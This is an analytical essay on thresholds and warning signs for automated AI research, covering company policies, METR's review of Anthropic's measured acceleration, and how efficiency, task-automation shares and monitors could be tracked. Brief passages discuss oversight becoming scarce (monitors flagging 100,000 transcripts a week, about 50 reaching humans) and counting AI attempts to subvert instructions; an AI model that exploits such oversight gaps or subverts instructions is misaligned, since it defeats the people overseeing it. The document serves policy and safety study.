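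A company crosses Threshold One when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The Automated Coder milestone is similar but comes much later, because it involves losing all the programmers. If output is proportional to staff, the threshold corresponds to a 2x productivity uplift from AI. Anthropic's staff survey would put the company well past that in early 2026, but Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x would put it below. Setting the cutoff at half the staff is as much a convention as setting it at twice the productivity, but managers can at least imagine choosing between losing the agents and losing half their staff.

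A company crosses Threshold Two when AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This is the closest of these thresholds to a software intelligence explosion, and Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross it. But "little" computing power means up to a hundred times what frontier developers use for training. If that refers to final training runs, it would be nearly ten times OpenAI's whole research computing budget for 2024. AI could therefore cross this threshold without being able to sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

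By Threshold One, developers should understand how their models are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents misusing computing power. By Threshold Two, they should be reporting new catastrophic risks to their governments and protecting their software from theft. These safeguards match what is lost at each threshold, which is oversight at the first and time at the second. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and want controls to increase as automation does. Most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for either threshold to start would be too late.

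The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants the government to set thresholds for automated AI research rather than proposing its own. Its paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to "pace" automated research. The government would identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds after careful analysis. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from those activities to safety research or to putting existing AI to use.

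A threshold for a particular activity could track risk more closely than one for overall speed. Progress paced by such thresholds might still be much faster than today's. But no such threshold exists until someone does the careful analysis needed to define it, and that analysis is most of the problem.

| Threshold | What it refers to | Nearest breakpoint | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
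| Anthropic, all research staff | Human role | Last human task | Needs none |
| Anthropic, doubled pace | Past speed | None | None in the wording |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Automation of research | Last human task | No number in the name |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Past speed | None | No number in the name |
| OpenAI, superhuman scientist | Human role | Beyond the last human task | Needs none |
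| OpenAI, fivefold pace | Past speed | Roughly the last human task | None in the definition |
| Forethought, threefold software progress | Past speed | None | Likely danger at that pace |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold One | Human role | An early form of the Automated Coder | None for "half" |
| Clymer and colleagues, Threshold Two | Speed of reaching dangerous abilities | Software intelligence explosion | Scale of the harm |

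### Anthropic reaches its line

Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace is the first of these thresholds to have faced a serious test. The company had already struggled to show that it was below the threshold. In February 2026 it reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of sixteen staff.

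In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July, Anthropic now rated the risk as "low". According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company gave this rating with less confidence than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

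METR then checked the argument against an unredacted version and other private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

The main evidence for a crossing was an acceleration factor of 1.97, which Zinner reports METR calculated from figures in the private report. Zinner also reports that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Over a year, a factor of 1.97 falls short of a doubling by only eleven days of progress at the old rate, and no available measurement is precise enough to tell the two apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's separate assessment of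 the pace of Anthropic's research and gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, which counts against its having crossed the threshold. But it believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Benchmark data was inconclusive. Fist and colleagues noted in August that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent ones showed no recent speed-up.

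Under Anthropic's wording, the cause of a speed-up also affects the baseline it is measured against. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year through 2024, 15 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. If AI caused the 2025 rise, the baseline is 10, the fastest earlier pace without AI's help, and the 2026 pace is double that. If something else caused the rise and the faster pace lasted long enough to count, the baseline is 15 and the 2026 pace is 1.33 times that. People who agreed on every measurement but not on the cause of the 2025 rise could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic was near its threshold.

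Anthropic changed its position within two weeks. On November 2, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, argued that the company had already crossed it. On November 9, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's research staff. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

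These statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. But Zinner notes that the company didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could challenge the August report's account of the acceleration because it had seen the private data. METR also saw some forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them, so the public can't judge the basis for the new decision.

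Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or the models. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models pursue the goals their developers intend. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. On November 10 it was still "evaluating the implications".

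### Is an early line good enough?

The episode gives some support to people who would settle for a conventional number. An early warning should come while the danger is still low, and METR thought the danger was low. It didn't matter much whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03, because the sensible response to either was to begin preparing. Anthropic also declared the line crossed even though most of the researchers who had studied the July data leaned toward thinking it hadn't been crossed by then. A company determined to deny a crossing probably wouldn't have done that.

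METR and Anthropic disagreed about measurements and causes, and nobody objected to the threshold of two, so a natural breakpoint would not have made the argument any easier. If the policy had referred to *r* instead, METR would have had to estimate a quantity that Forethought can only place between 0.4 and 3.6.

But admitting the crossing placed little burden on Anthropic, because the policy did not require a halt. A company has more reason to argue that a threshold is in the wrong place when crossing it triggers burdensome requirements, and the company can usually move the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and updated the research threshold between its two risk reports. When it announced the first of those versions, Anthropic (2026) said that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. *Responsible Scaling Policy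 v3*, a personal commentary published alongside it, acknowledged a move away from "hard commitments".

Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The revision matters because Anthropic says its models may give dangerous people significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it will struggle to convince outsiders that it had no other motive.

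In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore thresholds that they cross without visible harm, and wants them to honour the thresholds anyway. Early thresholds are especially vulnerable to this because they are designed to be crossed before any harm occurs, so a company can cite the lack of harm as evidence that the threshold was too low. That argument would be weaker for a threshold at the start of self-sustaining acceleration, because the danger would come from the growth that followed.

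A conventional threshold is therefore good enough for deciding when to start preparations, provided that the company fixes the baseline in advance and lets someone else check the figures. It is a weaker basis for stopping development, which is what OpenAI's Critical level calls for. OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as a generation and how many months are "several".

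## Whether a crossing can be seen in advance

The argument over Anthropic's threshold was about a pace of progress that the company had already reached. Safeguards that take months to prepare require a sign that appears before the threshold is crossed, which economists call a leading indicator. Each proposed breakpoint has different leading indicators, and most of the evidence for these indicators is inside the companies. Anthropic says that public benchmarks measure what models can do but not how much they speed up the development of new models.

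| Candidate | What someone would have to observe beforehand | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Last human task | Which tasks still need people, whether they all wait on one missing ability, and how much AI labour is available for them | The company, or evaluators working inside it |
| Automated Coder | What agents produce without programmers, compared with programmers without agents | The company; outsiders could run smaller trials |
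| Returns to software research (*r*) above one, with the loop closed | Growth in efficiency and in total research effort, and AI's share of that effort | The company; outsiders can make rough estimates |
| Self-sustaining acceleration before full automation | How much research effort each new model adds | The company |
| An acceleration that chips don't stop | How progress responds when AI labour and chips vary separately | The company |

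### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the closest look an outsider has had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR was at the company from August 12 to October 29 with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

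The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are also consistent with Anthropic's progress jumping once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continuing at the old pace. Adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in pace more plausible. People who could see only Anthropic's releases had no good way to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change.

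The 95% interval around the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

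Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer or a language model can grade. A true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

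Staff reports of their own productivity don't narrow the range much. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds a number like that believable. To double overall progress, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour if labour and chips matter equally. Keeping up the pace after the easier ideas have gone might take ten times the labour. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output by the spring. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

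Under Redwood Research's formula, a twofold uplift makes progress 1.3 times as fast, and a twelvefold uplift makes it 2.9 times as fast. Those are almost exactly the ends of METR's range.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

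Most of that list bears directly on the natural breakpoints. Algorithmic progress is half of what an economist needs to estimate *r*. Bottlenecks determine whether an acceleration can continue, and forecasts would give outsiders some warning. The public got an estimate of speed, which is a lagging indicator.

The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters particularly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR found no bottleneck, whether in computing power or in data, that was holding Anthropic back. But a bottleneck can stay hidden until AI labour has grown a great deal. In the earlier example with ten times the labour on the same chips, a laboratory that could never exceed five times its old research effort looked much like one with no limit. Without the analysis, readers can't tell whether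 METR's evidence would have revealed such a limit.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is fair, but it creates a problem because a detailed account of what is speeding up research is useful to both regulators and rivals. It also doesn't explain why, partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

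METR also has potential conflicts of interest. It disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

The episode is discouraging evidence on whether people can foresee a crossing. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They are among the best-informed people outside the companies, yet they learned of the change about a year after it began.

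### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes a different kind of indicator. Companies would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, including the 378 finest ones mentioned earlier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated each kind of task on Epoch AI's automation scale, where 5 means full automation.

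In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Two points don't determine a curve, so a rise from 1% to 26% in six months gives less warning than it seems to. A straight line through them reaches 99% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve gets there by mid-2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the same data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. All of these projections start from work that people still supervise. People will have no tasks left only when everything reaches level 5, and nothing has been recorded at level 5 so far, so there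 is no trend to extrapolate.

The index is also easy to distort unintentionally. A Claude model gives the ratings, so a new version could change the score by giving more generous ratings. Anthropic also weights each category by the staff time it takes, which can make the index fall as automation succeeds. Suppose one task takes half of everyone's time until AI begins to lead it, and people then spend a tenth as long on it. AI leads 50% of the work under the old weights but only 9% under the new ones, because the task now takes a smaller share of staff time. A company could avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, though the list of weighted tasks would slowly go out of date.

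We can learn very little about the distance to a crossing from agents' working hours unless somebody also measures what those hours produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. If an agent's hour were worth as much as an employee's and AI could do every research task, AI would be supplying 86% of the labour, enough for progress to accelerate on fixed chips at any *r* above 1.17. If an agent's hour were worth a tenth as much, *r* would have to exceed 2.7. The six-to-one ratio also covers employees who do no research.

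These figures are better evidence about oversight. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, according to IT之家, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Human attention could become too scarce for oversight long before any of the growth equations change regime, and a company can track this month by month.

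### The acceleration of 2024

Anthropic's doubled pace has a precedent. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace rising by 90% in April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and coding agents were still too weak to have caused it.

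An acceleration of this size therefore does not prove that a feedback loop has closed, and it may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated test results, estimates that the length of tasks models complete is growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets and companies can no longer increase its share so quickly.

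The episode also shows how long it can take to establish that a change has happened. Epoch AI's data included models from December 2025, about twenty months after the break it identified. The measurements also disagreed. Epoch AI dated the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024 and estimated it at 40%, whereas a move from threefold to tenfold growth a year more than doubles the growth rate.

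Much of the difficulty comes from uneven progress. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by only a point and a half between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by almost 27 points in the next nineteen months. Using the slow year as the baseline would give a twelvefold acceleration, whereas Epoch AI's longer comparison gives a little under twofold. METR raises the same concern about Anthropic, which had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025.

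### Why *r* is hard to follow through a change

The usual shortcut for estimating *r* from growth rates requires years of steady growth, which a crossing would end. This limits its use for tracking *r* directly, which would seem better than tracking speed.

Suppose a laboratory has a true *r* of about 1.05, with efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold. AI then starts to contribute, and total research effort grows tenfold a year. Efficiency responds gradually, and at some point its growth rate is twice what it was. An economist who divides that rate by the growth rate of staff alone gets an *r* of 2.1, while one who divides it by the growth rate of total research effort, including AI, gets 0.8. The two estimates are on opposite sides of 1, although the laboratory's true *r* hasn't changed.

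Faster progress from more chips can also look like a stronger feedback loop. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and chips. If AI triples one laboratory's labour while its chips stay the same, effort rises by a factor of 1.7. If AI raises another laboratory's labour by only half and the laboratory doubles its chips, effort rises by the same factor. The two laboratories would publish equally good models, but the second would owe most of its gain to the added chips, and its progress would slow if it stopped adding them.

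METR's published conclusion rules out faster growth in training compute, but not in the chips Anthropic uses for experiments, which Tadepalli suspects is a major factor. A company could settle this by holding one research team's chips constant and measuring how better models alone affect its results.

### How long an error can hide a crossing

The earlier example of fully automated research on fixed chips gives a way to work out how much warning a measurement of speed would provide. The first doubling of efficiency takes eight months, and nobody's effort is wasted. In the equations, efficiency becomes infinite after *T* months, where:

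*T* = 8 / (1 − 2^(1/*r* − 1))

The pace reaches *M* times its starting value after:

*T* × (1 − 1/*M*) months

So the pace has risen by 20% a sixth of the way to *T*, and it has doubled halfway there.

If a measurement of pace can be up to 20% too high, an observer can be sure of an acceleration only when the reading is more than 20% above the old pace. The table shows what happens if the observer measures the average pace over the past year and the pace was steady before the acceleration began.

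| *r* | Current pace is up 20% (months) | Yearly average is up 20% | Current pace has doubled | Warning before the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 41 | 47 | 123 | 76 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 18 | 37 | 19 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 3.6 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

At an *r* of 1.05, the error hides the acceleration for almost four years, but the pace then takes another six years to double, so the delay in detecting it does little harm. At an *r* of 2, the acceleration shows up in the yearly average within ten months. By then the current pace has risen by more than half, and four months later it will have doubled. That would leave enough time to tighten access to a model, but hardly enough to negotiate a pause among several countries.

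Measuring progress over a shorter period would reveal a change sooner, but the measurement would be noisier. The uncertainty in two models' scores stays the same however close together in time the models are, while the progress between them shrinks, so an error of 20% over a year becomes one of 80% over three months.

Real errors are larger than 20%. METR's central estimate was 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3, which is 35% lower. With a margin that wide, the average would have to rise by about 54% to rule out an unchanged pace. At an *r* of 2, that would take 15 months, about a month longer than the doubling. At an *r* of 1.2, it would take 31 months, which is five months before the doubling.

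The starting speed matters at least as much. Forethought guesses that full automation would shorten the first doubling to a month or two. If it took one month, every figure in the table would shrink to an eighth, but only if the observer measured the pace every six weeks instead of every year. The warning at an *r* of 2 would then be two weeks.

Most crossings that are hard to see therefore leave time to respond. The exception is a crossing at a laboratory whose *r* is only just above one but whose progress is already very fast when the loop closes. The danger there comes from the speed, so a test for acceleration could miss it.

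### Which signs give the most warning

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed metrics that cover much more than speed. They treat tests of AI's research ability, and randomised trials that compare it with people's, as leading indicators. Other metrics track what happens in practice: how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, what permissions AI systems have, how a company divides its computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital such as chips. For oversight, they suggest counting attempts by AI to subvert its instructions and rechecking past work for errors that human reviewers missed.

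None of these tracks automation perfectly, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. If a company hands more important decisions to AI while reviewers find more defects in AI's work, the combination is more worrying than either trend alone. The same approach would help with *r*. A fall in the cost of running AI is a stronger sign of a closing loop if AI also uses a larger share of the computing budget and researchers spend less time on routine work.

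The indicators differ a lot in how much warning they give and how easily a company can bend them.

| Indicator | Warning it could give | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI leads | Early for full automation; none by itself for self-sustaining acceleration | The company chooses the list, the weights and the judge |
| Staff's estimates of their uplift | Some for the Automated Coder | The answer depends on the question |
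| Efficiency at a fixed level of ability | Potentially early for self-sustaining acceleration, if research effort is known too | Tuning to the test, or cheaper hardware mistaken for better software |
| Pace of progress | Little when the acceleration is strong | Choice of baseline and benchmarks; growth in chips |
| Revenue | Little, but outsiders can see it | Changes in which companies make up the total |

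Surveys are easy to run but unreliable. In a survey on AI use by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2 times. A company could double its apparent uplift by asking about speed rather than value.

Revenue is harder to inflate, but its growth is easy to misread. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over the whole period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. If two companies grow at constant rates like these, growth in their combined revenue still accelerates because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total. For example, if that company starts with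 a tenth of the revenue, the total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Efficiency is the most promising of these signs for predicting self-sustaining acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the conditions hold. Outsiders can also measure part of this growth by finding the cheapest openly available model that reaches a fixed score, then repeating the test a few months later. This measurement is vulnerable to benchmark tuning, because developers can train a small model to pass one test without making it better at research. Using tests that developers haven't seen would help.

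But efficiency gives early warning only in combination with research effort. A company that knew both, and knew how much of the effort came from AI, could estimate *r* multiplied by AI's share of research labour and watch it approach one. It could do this while growth was still slowing, when a measurement of speed would be misleading. This would give the company a forecast, which speed can't provide, though the uncertainty in *r* would make the date very rough.

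### What companies would need to publish

The most useful publication would be a regular series of efficiency figures showing how much computing power it takes to train, and separately to run, a model at each of several fixed levels of ability. The series would have to include unreleased models and give the date when employees began to use each one. Without those dates, outsiders would see a model's effect on research only after the company released the model, if it ever did.

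Companies would also need to report the effort behind those gains, with separate figures for staff hours in research and for the computing power that goes to AI researchers, to experiments and to final training runs. Anthropic's proposal to publish how it allocates computing power is a start. The 15% test that Cunningham and colleagues devised would also require an estimate of how much research effort each new model contributes, preferably from a trial in which some teams get the new model a few weeks before the others.

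To help predict when AI will automate the last human task, a company should publish its task categories and keep their weights and the judge fixed for a year or more. A list of the tasks at the lowest levels of automation, with the reason AI can't yet do each, would be more useful than the overall percentage. If the same reason applied to many tasks, one new model might automate many of them at once.

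Companies could publish much of this as an index, with a past year set to 100, and keep the methods secret. Rivals would learn that large gains were possible, which is valuable to know, but not how to get them. An index would also have prevented some of the confusion over Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

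Forecasts need different treatment, because a company that publishes its expectations for the next model reveals its plans. It could instead give its forecasts to an evaluator before training begins, and the evaluator could report afterwards how accurate they were. A company that had repeatedly underestimated its progress would then find it harder to reassure people about the next model.

Someone also has to check the figures. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Several organisations would be harder to pressure than one, but the arrangement would still depend on what Anthropic let them disclose. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, including the distribution of computing power and AI's use in high-stakes decisions, and perhaps publish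 totals for the industry. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide an acceleration in research at a single company.
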